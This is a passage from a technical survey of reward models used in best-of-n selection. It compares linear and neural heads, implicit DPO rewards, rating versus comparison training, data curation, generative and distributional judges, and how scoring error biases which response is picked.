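| | One extra layer | 2.4 million | 73.9 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
| | Larger block | 19 million | 74.0 | 58.3 | 56.0 |

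The three tests cover language understanding, common sense and reading comprehension. Replacing the linear head with one 12,000 times as large raised the score by half a point on average across the six comparisons. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović say that the largest head was best on all three tests with either loss, but the linear head beat it on GLUE with the pairwise loss. The scores have no error bars, so some of the differences may come from the random seed.

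A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers froze the trained backbone and trained a new 19-million-parameter head for each group of tests. Each new head scored less than 0.3 points higher than the original on its own tests, so the original head had already extracted nearly all the information that such a head could use from the backbone.

A large head was not enough on backbones that had never had this training. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović trained heads on frozen Qwen1.5 models. With the 1.8-billion-parameter chat model, the head answered 53.3% of the reading questions correctly, while choosing the answer to which the same model gave the highest average token probability was right 67.5% of the time. The head did better on GLUE, scoring 62.4 against 53.9. The researchers conclude that the frozen embeddings lacked features needed for long texts. However, they didn't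 retrain the Qwen models for comparison. Most of their labels marked correct answers to test questions, so the experiments are weaker evidence about human preferences.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, trains a larger backbone, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, together with the head. It uses linear heads for all its methods except one that models uncertainty, and reports that an MLP head did not improve the others. It gives no figures for this, and it judges each method by the language model that method produced, not by the reward model's accuracy. Most of the MLP heads in the uncertainty method train without changing the backbone, so they resemble heads on fixed embeddings, where a nonlinear form can help more. These results agree with the earlier finding in *Regularizing Hidden States* that a linear head worked better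 overall on a retrained backbone.

Some recent designs still use a neural head. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that takes several candidates in one input and applies a two-layer network to the embedding at the end of each. Training maximises the probability of the best candidate, and the loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss when there are two candidates. The backbone processes text from left to right, so the embedding of the third candidate can reflect the first two, and a score may depend on the order of the candidates.

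Changing where the model reads the score may help more than changing the head's shape. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, take an output rᵢ at the end of each sentence and treat the change since the previous sentence as that sentence's reward. The score of the response is

R = Σ vᵢ(rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)

where r₀ is the output at the end of the prompt. The weights vᵢ come from an attention mechanism that compares the text up to each sentence with the whole response. If all the weights were equal, everything but the first and last outputs would cancel, and the model would rank responses to the same prompt exactly as the standard design does.

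With the same data, training settings and 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, this model scored 2.7 points higher on RewardBench than the standard design. Another language model judged how often the response each reward model picked from 32 candidates beat the language model's default response, and this model's win rate was over 5 points higher than that of the other reward models. But a version that simply averaged the raw outputs at the sentence ends did worse than the standard design.

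### Scores from the model's own token probabilities

A language model can also serve as a reward model without any head. Suppose training changes the probability that it gives to response y from π₀(y | x) to π(y | x). The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where β is a positive constant. With β = 0.1, a response that has become three times as probable has a reward of 0.11. DPO, the method that trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss. Every model trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, which makes it tempting to reuse it for best-of-n.

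Implicit rewards are often less accurate than those from an explicit head. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. They prove that an implicit reward model can learn to score responses correctly without learning to write good ones, contrary to an existing explanation that it is less accurate because it must learn both. A model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while making correct responses at most e^(δ/β) times as likely overall as they were before training. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer would still almost never write one.

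They checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find. On new networks, the implicit model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model never produced a valid route itself.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a training step on one comparison changes the score of another response. If the backbone is frozen, the change under an explicit head is proportional to

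e(x̄, ȳ) · (e(x, preferred) − e(x, rejected))

where ȳ is the other response and x̄ is its prompt. The score rises if the embedding of ȳ is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, even if the two responses have no words in common. For an implicit reward, the corresponding formula adds up a term for every pair of token positions in the two responses, and the sign of each term depends on whether the tokens are the same.

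Suppose a model is trained to choose the one-word answer "Yes" over "No" and is then tested on "Sure" and "Never". The last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token, and if the rest of the model is frozen, training changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" change by the same factor, because all probabilities have to sum to one. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal, and the model does no better than chance. An explicit head chooses correctly if the backbone represents "Sure" as similar to "Yes". In longer answers, two words that could each fill the same place compete for probability, so making one more likely can lower the implicit reward of a good paraphrase that uses the other.

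The researchers tested this prediction with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Training rewarded four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

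They also trained both kinds on ordinary data, with backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters. These experiments go beyond the theory's assumptions because training changed the backbone too. The table gives average accuracy over six language models.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit head (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
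| | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The mathematics results strongly support the explanation. Both kinds of model learned the training task almost perfectly, but the implicit models did no better than chance on mathematics problems from another benchmark. The chat results are less clear. The implicit models scored lower throughout, but paraphrasing and translation lowered their scores by only 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test partly measures how models handle new wording, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words.

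Implicit rewards did much better than the explicit head when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, and the theory doesn't explain why. The explicit head is the safer choice when training and use involve similar requests, as they usually do when a developer collects comparisons for a particular product. In best-of-n, candidates often express the same content in different words, so if the score depends on wording, the choice among them will be based partly on irrelevant differences.

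### Training on ratings

A reward model can also learn from ratings of single responses. The model uses the same head and backbone, but training minimises the squared difference between the score and the rating. This method, called regression, fixes the zero point that comparisons leave undetermined. If raters use a scale from 0 to 4, a score near 4 means the response is excellent, whatever the prompt. A system could then reject all n candidates if the best one scored below 2, which Bradley-Terry scores alone would not justify.

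Comparisons aren't affected by how strict a rater is, because strictness lowers that person's ratings of both responses. They can also reveal small differences that ratings miss. In the data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness rating.

Wang and colleagues had people rate and compare the same responses to test the two methods on matched data. People also said whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, which gives a strength m of 1, 2 or 3. One version of the loss uses m as a margin, −log σ(gap − m), where the gap is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. Another uses m as a weight, −m log σ(gap), so a "much better" preference counts as much as three "slightly better" ones. The table gives scores on RewardBench with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the backbone.

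| Training | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 | |
| Comparisons, strength ignored | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, strength as margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, strength as weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best versions of the two methods differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error on a benchmark of this size. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of preferences. Training on ratings first and comparisons second gave the best result, and extrapolating the change in weights between those two stages raised the score to 94.1. RewardBench scores were already close to their maximum, so a harder test might have shown a larger difference between the methods.

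The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, while the final Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench. Neither range is better for choosing among responses to one prompt.

### How much the data matters

Changing the training data has had larger effects than any of these changes to the head or loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the plain Bradley-Terry loss and put nearly all their effort into the comparison data. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. The larger model still scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

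A separate reward model was trained in the same way on each of 39 public datasets to find out how good the existing data was. The models' averages ranged from 44.8% to 69.4%. Combining all the datasets gave 68.9%, slightly less than the best one alone. In another test, adding 12 million comparisons with their original labels barely improved the model.

Language models labelled much of the public data, and their systematic errors introduce bias that more labels of the same kind can't remove. Deleting or correcting the faulty labels changes what the reward model learns.

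Liu and colleagues did this in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, using some of the human decisions as examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, looked for the kinds of comparison it got wrong, collected more of those and repeated the process eight times. In the second stage, they trained another reward model only on the comparisons that people had checked. They kept a public comparison if its label agreed with this model and with either the best model from the first stage or the language model judges.

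An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 comparisons from an early version of this data outperformed the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Human guidance accounted for much of the improvement. After eight rounds, a model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2%. Filtering with only a reward model and language models raised this to 74.2%, and filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0%. Reversing labels that the process had marked as wrong brought the average to 83.0%. People who examined a sample of the reversed labels agreed with 92% of the reversals.

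The backbone still matters when the data is the same. Among the Qwen3 models, the average rose from 70.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3% at 8 billion. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached 85.8%, so model family made almost as much difference as a thirteenfold increase in size. On the human votes in PPE, the Llama version scored 77.3% and the Qwen3 version 70.6%, so the Qwen3 score was well below the limit set by disagreement among voters.

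The evidence that architecture matters less is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not try different heads on their curated data. They compared published reward models based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and none of the variants with a modified loss had a higher average than the original. They caution that this may not hold for other models. A cleaner comparison uses the smaller Gemma-2-2B, on which another team had also built a reward model. The version trained on the curated data averaged 74.0% and the other team's averaged 65.8%, although their training methods may also have differed.

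The source of the labels can also determine which reward model scores higher. The final model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* scored 85.7% on RewardBench's Chat Hard section, while an earlier Skywork model scored 91.4%. Wang and colleagues found that the two scored within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people. The Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, possibly because its training data included judgements by GPT-4.

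Matching sources also helps when predicting human votes. Among the 39 public datasets, 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena produced the most accurate model on PPE's human votes, which come from the same website. The model scored 69.4% on those votes but averaged 61.7% over the seven benchmarks. A developer who wants to predict what a particular group of users will choose may therefore do better with that group's own comparisons than with the dataset with the highest average score.

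## Reward models that write a judgement or predict a distribution

The reward models described so far output a single number for each response. Generative reward models write a judgement instead, and distributional ones predict a distribution over possible scores.

### From a written judgement to a score

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reward model receives a prompt containing a user's question, two responses and instructions for judging them. It first classifies the question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For a chat question, it writes weighted criteria, justifies them and compares the responses on each one. It ends its judgement with a marked A or B, which a program reads.

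In one example, a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the model gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It chose the second response, partly because the first listed symptoms it described as atypical, such as vision loss, which is a known complication of the disease. The weights are only text, and no formula computes the verdict from them.

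A reward model that writes a judgement can include a numerical score when one is needed. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles suited to the request, then a critique of the responses, and then a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each one.

Another method uses the probability of the verdict. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, have the model write a critique that ends by answering whether the solution is correct. The score is

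P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

where both probabilities are for the word that follows the critique. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. A different critique of the same solution could lead to a different score, so Lee and colleagues sample 10 or 16 critiques and average the results. Averaging reduces the variance that comes from sampling, but it doesn't remove errors that all the critiques share.

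### Scoring one, two or many responses at a time

A model that judges responses one at a time needs one call per response. If the model compares two at a time, the number of calls depends on how the system arranges the comparisons.

| Method | Calls for n = 16 |
|---|---|
| Each response alone | 16 |
| Every pair, in both orders | 240 |
| Every pair, in one order | 120 |
| Six Swiss-style rounds | 48 |
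| Knockout tournament | 15 |
| All responses in one prompt | 1 |

Sampling several judgements multiplies these numbers. Ten judgements of each response alone would take 160 calls.

The knockout needs few comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate. If the judge favors the best candidate 80% of the time and its errors are independent, that candidate wins all four rounds only 41% of the time. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a Swiss-style schedule, a chess tournament format that eliminates nobody. For 16 candidates, its formula gives six rounds of eight comparisons. The method then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results, so a candidate can recover from one bad verdict.

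Putting all the candidates in one prompt takes a single call, but the rankings can be unstable. *RMGAP* (2026) tested this with two large language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The best generative result for picking the preferred response was 49.3%, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 scalar model scored 49.2%. But on the benchmark's measure of ranking consistency, ranking in one prompt scored 16.3%, compared with 58.0% for the scalar model.

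### Training a model to judge

Any language model that follows instructions can act as a judge without further training. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback. The model was right 52.3% of the time when it chose directly, and 67.8% when it reasoned first and took a majority vote over several attempts.

*Generative Verifiers* (2024), from Google, treated reward modelling as next-token prediction, the task on which language models are pretrained. Lee and colleagues follow this approach. They have a larger language model, QwQ-32B, write critiques of solutions already known to be right or wrong, and they keep only the critiques that reach the correct verdict. The reward model then learns to reproduce them by minimising

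−(1/L) Σ log p(vᵢ | x, v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁)

where x is the question with its solution and v₁ to v_L are the tokens of the critique, including the verdict. Since the verdict is only one of perhaps hundreds of tokens, most of this loss concerns the wording of the critique.

Imitating correct judgements may teach a model little about avoiding incorrect ones. In *Generative Reward Models*, a model fine-tuned only on its own correct judgements scored 67.4%, no better than before fine-tuning. Training with DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect judgement raised the score to 73.9%. *CE-RM* (2026) describes DPO on such pairs as the usual method in early work.

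Most recent models use reinforcement learning, with the reward model itself as the policy. RM-R1 receives a reward of 1 when it chooses the response labelled as better and −1 otherwise. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of judgements for the same pair and compares each judgement's reward with the group average. If six of eight judgements are right, the average is 0.5, so each right judgement is 0.5 above it and each wrong one is 1.5 below. Training then makes the right judgements more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the pair.

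Chen and colleagues first trained RM-R1 on about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models. The 32-billion-parameter version's accuracy on RewardBench was 85.8% before any training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Adding the criteria and the division into question types raised it to 90.8%, and starting from the stronger models' judgements raised it to 91.4%. DeepSeek-GRM is trained similarly, but is rewarded only if it gives the best response a strictly higher score than all the others. Removing the written principles lowered its average over four benchmark scores from 69.9% to 67.5%.

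Longer reasoning tends to make judgements more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the limit on a judgement from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The kind of reasoning also matters, as Zhang and colleagues showed with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained one version on broad judgements, which merge criteria from several sampled critiques, and another on deep judgements, which solve the task before assessing the responses. A third version, Mix-GRM, learned from broad judgements for preference questions and deep ones for questions with a correct answer.

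| Training judgements | Preference, imitation only (%) | Correctness, imitation only (%) | Preference, after reinforcement learning (%) | Correctness, after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, the broad and deep styles each helped on one kind of question and hurt on the other. Afterwards, the deep version matched the broad one on preference questions, so a broad style may not be necessary for judging preference. The mixed version was still the best on both kinds of question.

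A reward based only on the verdict also reinforces judgements that are right for bad reasons, because guessing between two responses succeeds half the time. In their paper on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues add a bonus when a correct verdict comes with a critique that makes the same main points as a human one. GPT-5 mini measures the overlap, and in a check of 49 critiques it agreed with the researchers' own assessment 86% of the time. For training pairs without a human critique, another reward model predicts the bonus.

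The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) The difference was much larger when the reward models chose among eight programs. A single program passed its tests 77.1% of the time. Choosing with the model trained only on verdicts lowered this to 75.0%, while choosing with the one trained with the bonus raised it to 86.0%.

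### Comparisons with scalar reward models

The fairest comparisons of Bradley-Terry and generative reward models use the same backbone and data for both. In *Generative Reward Models*, a Bradley-Terry model and generative models trained on UltraFeedback all reached about 73 to 74% accuracy on held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues built a Bradley-Terry model on Gemma-2-27B, the backbone of DeepSeek-GRM, and trained it on all the training data it could use.

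| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | RMB (%) | PPE, human votes (%) | PPE, correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 81.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 69.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 60.4 |

The generative model scores 11 points higher than the scalar model on RMB but almost 7 points lower on the correctness part of PPE, and their averages differ by little more than a point. The lower correctness score is surprising, since written reasoning should help most there. Even with 32 judgements per item, which take much more computation, the generative model scores lower than the scalar model on both parts of PPE.

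Lee and colleagues found that generative models had a clearer advantage in selecting correct answers across 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Both kinds of model had the same backbones and learned from solutions labelled right or wrong. But the generative model also learned from critiques written by QwQ-32B and judged each solution ten times, so its advantage may partly reflect better training data and more computation.

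In their January 2026 paper on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues found that scalar models scored higher than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best scalar model of that size averaged 68.7% over the seven benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for their own generative model. Generative models improved more with size. Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model averaged 73.0%, while the best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 71.8%. Chen and colleagues report the same pattern on three other benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 3.6 points below an 8-billion-parameter scalar model, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 2.7 points above a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

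The January study doesn't isolate the effect of size. Its scalar models came from different teams and used different data, and none was trained on HelpSteer3, which supplied both training data for the generative models and one of the seven tests. Before being trained as judges, the 7-billion-parameter generative model averaged 52.1% and the 32-billion-parameter one 66.7%. That training added about 11 points to the small model and 6 to the large one, so the steep rise with size came from the language models themselves. Scalar models also improve with size when the data stays the same, as the Skywork-V2 models based on Qwen3 did between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

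Generative models may depend more than Bradley-Terry models on a backbone that can already reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct but could not train a working generative model from it, so it used a reasoning model with 49 billion parameters instead. Small generative models usually do worse than Bradley-Terry models, but the task can reverse this. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter generative model agreed with expert judgements of stories 64.5% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a Bradley-Terry model.

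Other experiments compare judges that write out their reasoning with judges that output only a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained both kinds from the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same preference data. The reasoning judge averaged 81.2% and the verdict-only judge 77.4%. A verdict-only judge that had first learned from the stronger models' judgements reached 77.8%, so those judgements account for 0.4 points of the gap.

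Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared the two kinds on pairs of stories at five model sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but training a policy with them often gave worse results. The two kinds were also trained differently, and the labels came from a larger language model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on agreement with people.

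### Order effects, ties and cost

A judge that compares two responses may favor the one presented first. Raychev and colleagues ran the judge on each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdicts contradicted each other. This doubles the number of judge runs, and it works better for gathering training data than for best-of-n, where the system must return a response even when the top two candidates get contradictory verdicts.

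Training can reduce position effects if it includes every pair in both orders. Raychev and colleagues also tried giving correct judgements a bonus when the majority verdict was right in both orders, but it had no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct judgement in a group, and GRPO cancels the doubling when it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Liu and colleagues shuffle the responses before each sampled judgement, so that position effects tend to average out. They did not report how much of the gain from sampling came from shuffling.

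Ties are unavoidable when a model gives 16 candidates whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Adding up the scores from several judgements makes ties rarer, since the sum of 32 scores can take 289 values. With DeepSeek-GRM, the average benchmark score rose from 67.9% with one sampled judgement to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Some of this gain comes from reducing random errors and some from breaking ties.

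Probabilities break ties with less computation because they are not limited to whole numbers. Liu and colleagues trained a more conventional judge for comparison, using the same Gemma backbone and all the compatible data. A majority vote over eight judgements raised its average from 67.0% to 67.6%, and weighting the votes by token probability raised it to 68.1%. The largest improvement came from training a scalar model to recognise bad judgements and adding up only the better half of DeepSeek-GRM's 32 judgements, which gave 72.8%.

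The greatest disadvantage of written judgements is the computation they require. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured the computation needed to choose among 32 solutions to a competition problem. Writing the solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Checking them with a scalar model added 2%, while checking each of them once with a generative model added more than 150%. The generative check took nearly 76 times as much computation as the scalar one, but the generative model had 32 billion parameters and the scalar model 1.5 billion. If computation is roughly proportional to model size, a generative check would take about 3.6 times as much as a scalar check by a model of the same size.

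A scalar model uses less computation than a generative one, so a fair comparison lets it spend the difference on sampling more candidates. Montgomery and colleagues did this with a method that combines majority voting with scalar scores by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, with 32 solutions each, this method was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for majority voting and 60.8% for ordinary best-of-n with the scalar model. A similar combination was up to 15.3 percentage points more accurate than the generative method at equal running time. The generative method was more accurate once the budget was large enough that further candidates added little.

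*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that generative checking needed up to eight times as much computation as majority voting to match its accuracy. Majority voting only works when different responses can give the same answer, so this result doesn't apply to tasks such as writing condolence letters.

*IRPM* (2026) trains a model to write a judgement and score one response at a time, even though its data consists of comparisons. During training, it samples a group of scores for the preferred response and another for the rejected one, and bases the reward on how the two groups compare. Choosing among 16 candidates then takes 16 calls instead of up to 240 with pairwise comparisons.

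The other remedy is to reason only about difficult cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first samples several quick answers. If at least 80% agree, the system accepts the majority answer. Otherwise, it samples longer reasoning and uses a small scoring model to pick the best. About 58% of benchmark items needed no long reasoning. On RM-Bench, the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 70.1% and 76.4%, almost the same as RM-R1 models built on the same language models (70.2% and 76.1%). Skipping long reasoning when the quick answers agree therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little. However, a biased judge can give the same wrong answer every time, and the system would then accept it without longer reasoning.

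### Predicting a distribution of rewards

A distributional reward model predicts how the scores of a response are spread, in addition to their average. With a Gaussian head, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If the rewards of two responses are independent, the probability that A's is higher is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same difference in means is less decisive when the spreads are large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of this general approach. One way to obtain it is to give every response random variation of the same size with a Gumbel distribution, which makes the differences logistic.

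A Gaussian has a single peak, so it describes divided opinion poorly. If half the raters give a letter 0 and half give it 4, the best-fitting Gaussian is centred on 2, a score that nobody gave. A quantile head avoids assuming a single peak by predicting a fixed set of percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. For the 90th percentile, its loss penalises a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that 90% of ratings fall below. But the head can produce impossible results, such as an 80th percentile above the 90th, and its estimates of extreme percentiles are unstable.

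*Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, borrows a technique from image generators. During training, Wang and colleagues mix a human rating r₀ with random noise ε:

r_t = √a · r₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the rating remains. A small transformer receives the noisy value, the noise level and the response's embedding from a frozen backbone, and learns to predict ε. To score a new response, the system starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, which produces one possible reward. It does this 32 times from different starting noise. The results can form several peaks, and the expensive backbone runs only once.

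The main version learned from 569,000 responses rated on up to 19 qualities. A second version learned from comparisons. Because comparisons contain no ratings, Wang and colleagues gave the preferred and rejected responses artificial targets one point apart and added a Bradley-Terry loss.

The diffusion model averaged 66.2% over six benchmark scores. ArmoRM, a scalar model with the same training data and backbone, averaged 62.3%. The diffusion model led by 13.4 points on RMB, and without that benchmark its average lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0. The original scalar head for the frozen backbone averaged 64.3%, although it had different training data. A Gaussian model, URM, averaged 66.1%, so being able to represent several peaks did not clearly improve accuracy. The diffusion head is also nonlinear and larger than a linear head, which may explain some of its lead over the scalar models.

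### What the spread means and how selection can use it

A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about a response or that the model has had too little training data similar to it. A head trained on ratings mainly captures the disagreement, because it is trained to reproduce how ratings varied among similar responses. More data would make its estimate of that variation more precise but wouldn't make the variation smaller. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, but this is harder to detect with a single head because the head may predict a narrow range for an unfamiliar response. Researchers more often estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much the predictions in an ensemble differ.

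Wang and colleagues tested their diffusion model on responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Its predicted distributions were an average of 0.80 points from the actual ratings, compared with 1.03 for the overall distribution of ratings. The model predicted separate peaks for 63% of the responses that had received both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings were within a point of each other. Separate peaks are therefore weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

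The spread of a generative model's sampled scores instead reflects randomness in writing the judgement. In one example from the diffusion paper, 100 scores from DeepSeek-GRM formed a single narrow peak, while the diffusion model predicted several peaks.

The simplest way to use a distribution in best-of-n is to average it for each response and pick the response with the highest mean. The diffusion model needs many samples to estimate this mean. On RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 56.5% with one sample and 65.6% with 32. The extra samples mostly remove noise that the method introduces, though Wang and colleagues describe this as using more computation to improve accuracy. ArmoRM, which produces a single deterministic score, reached 66.5% on the same benchmark.

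A system can also penalise uncertain candidates by ranking them on μ − λσ, where μ is the mean of the predicted score and σ is its standard deviation. With λ = 0.4, a response with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.6 scores 2.36, so it ranks below one with a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which scores 2.48. If the spread reflects the model's ignorance, the penalty helps guard against overrated responses. If it reflects disagreement among people, the penalty favours responses that nobody minds over ones that many love and some dislike, and whether that is better depends on the purpose. The gains in the experiments were tiny. With 32 candidates on PPE's correctness tasks, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%, or about four more prompts out of 2,555.

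The distribution was more useful for deciding when not to trust the reward model. Wang and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked candidate was better than the first, and set aside the 30% of prompts where this probability was highest. On the rest, accuracy at choosing the most helpful response in RMB rose from 65.7% to 72.2%, and on PPE's mathematics problems from 50.8% to 57.0%. A scalar model could also set aside prompts where its top two scores are close, so these gains don't prove that the distribution's spread adds information. With either kind of model, the system could send the doubtful prompts to a person or to a slower generative judge.

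## How bias and variance affect the response picked

Suppose a response deserves a reward of 2.0. A developer trains the same reward model many times, with different samples of comparisons and different seeds, and its scores for this response average 2.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The bias is then 0.3 and the variance 0.16. If a test compares the score with one person's rating, and such ratings vary around the true reward with a standard deviation of 0.8, label noise adds a third term:

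expected squared error = bias² + variance + label noise = 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.89

No reward model can remove the 0.64, because it comes from the rating used in the test. Random noise in the training labels, by contrast, mainly increases the variance, because it makes the scores depend more on which labels the sample contains.

Squared error is a poor guide to how well a reward model picks responses, because it includes errors that all the candidates for a prompt share, and these cancel when their scores are compared. If the errors in two scores each have variance v and a correlation of ρ, the difference between the scores has variance 2v(1 − ρ). For the chat scores in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, the differences would have had a variance of about 7.6 if the errors were independent. The actual variance was 2.4, which suggests that roughly two thirds of the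 variance was common to both responses and did not affect which one was picked.

Once a reward model is trained, a response it scores 0.5 too high has the same advantage in selection whether the error came from bias or variance. The distinction matters for reducing the error, because collecting more labels or averaging several reward models reduces variance but not bias.

### Independent Gaussian errors

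Suppose the candidates' true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance s², so the scores have variance 1 + s². Let mₙ be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 1.766 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly with n and never exceeds √(2 log n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound the gain from any selection rule.

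The winner's expected score is mₙ√(1 + s²). On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of any score is true reward and the rest is error, so the winner's expected true reward is mₙ/√(1 + s²). The pairwise accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(1/√(1 + s²))/π

| s | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Winner's score, n = 16 | Winner's true reward, n = 16 | Winner's true reward, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.24 |
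| 0.5 | 85 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 75 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 65 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.45 |

With s = 1, the winner of 16 scores 2.50 but has a true reward of 1.25. The errors average zero over all the candidates, but a candidate is more likely to win if its error is positive. As the reward model gets worse, the winning score rises and the winner's true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

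Halving every score would correct the overstatement for s = 1 without changing the pick. If some scores are less reliable than others, they need a larger correction, which can change the pick. A candidate that scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected true reward of 1.0, while one that scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true reward of 1.2. Best-of-n would return the first, although the second is the better choice.

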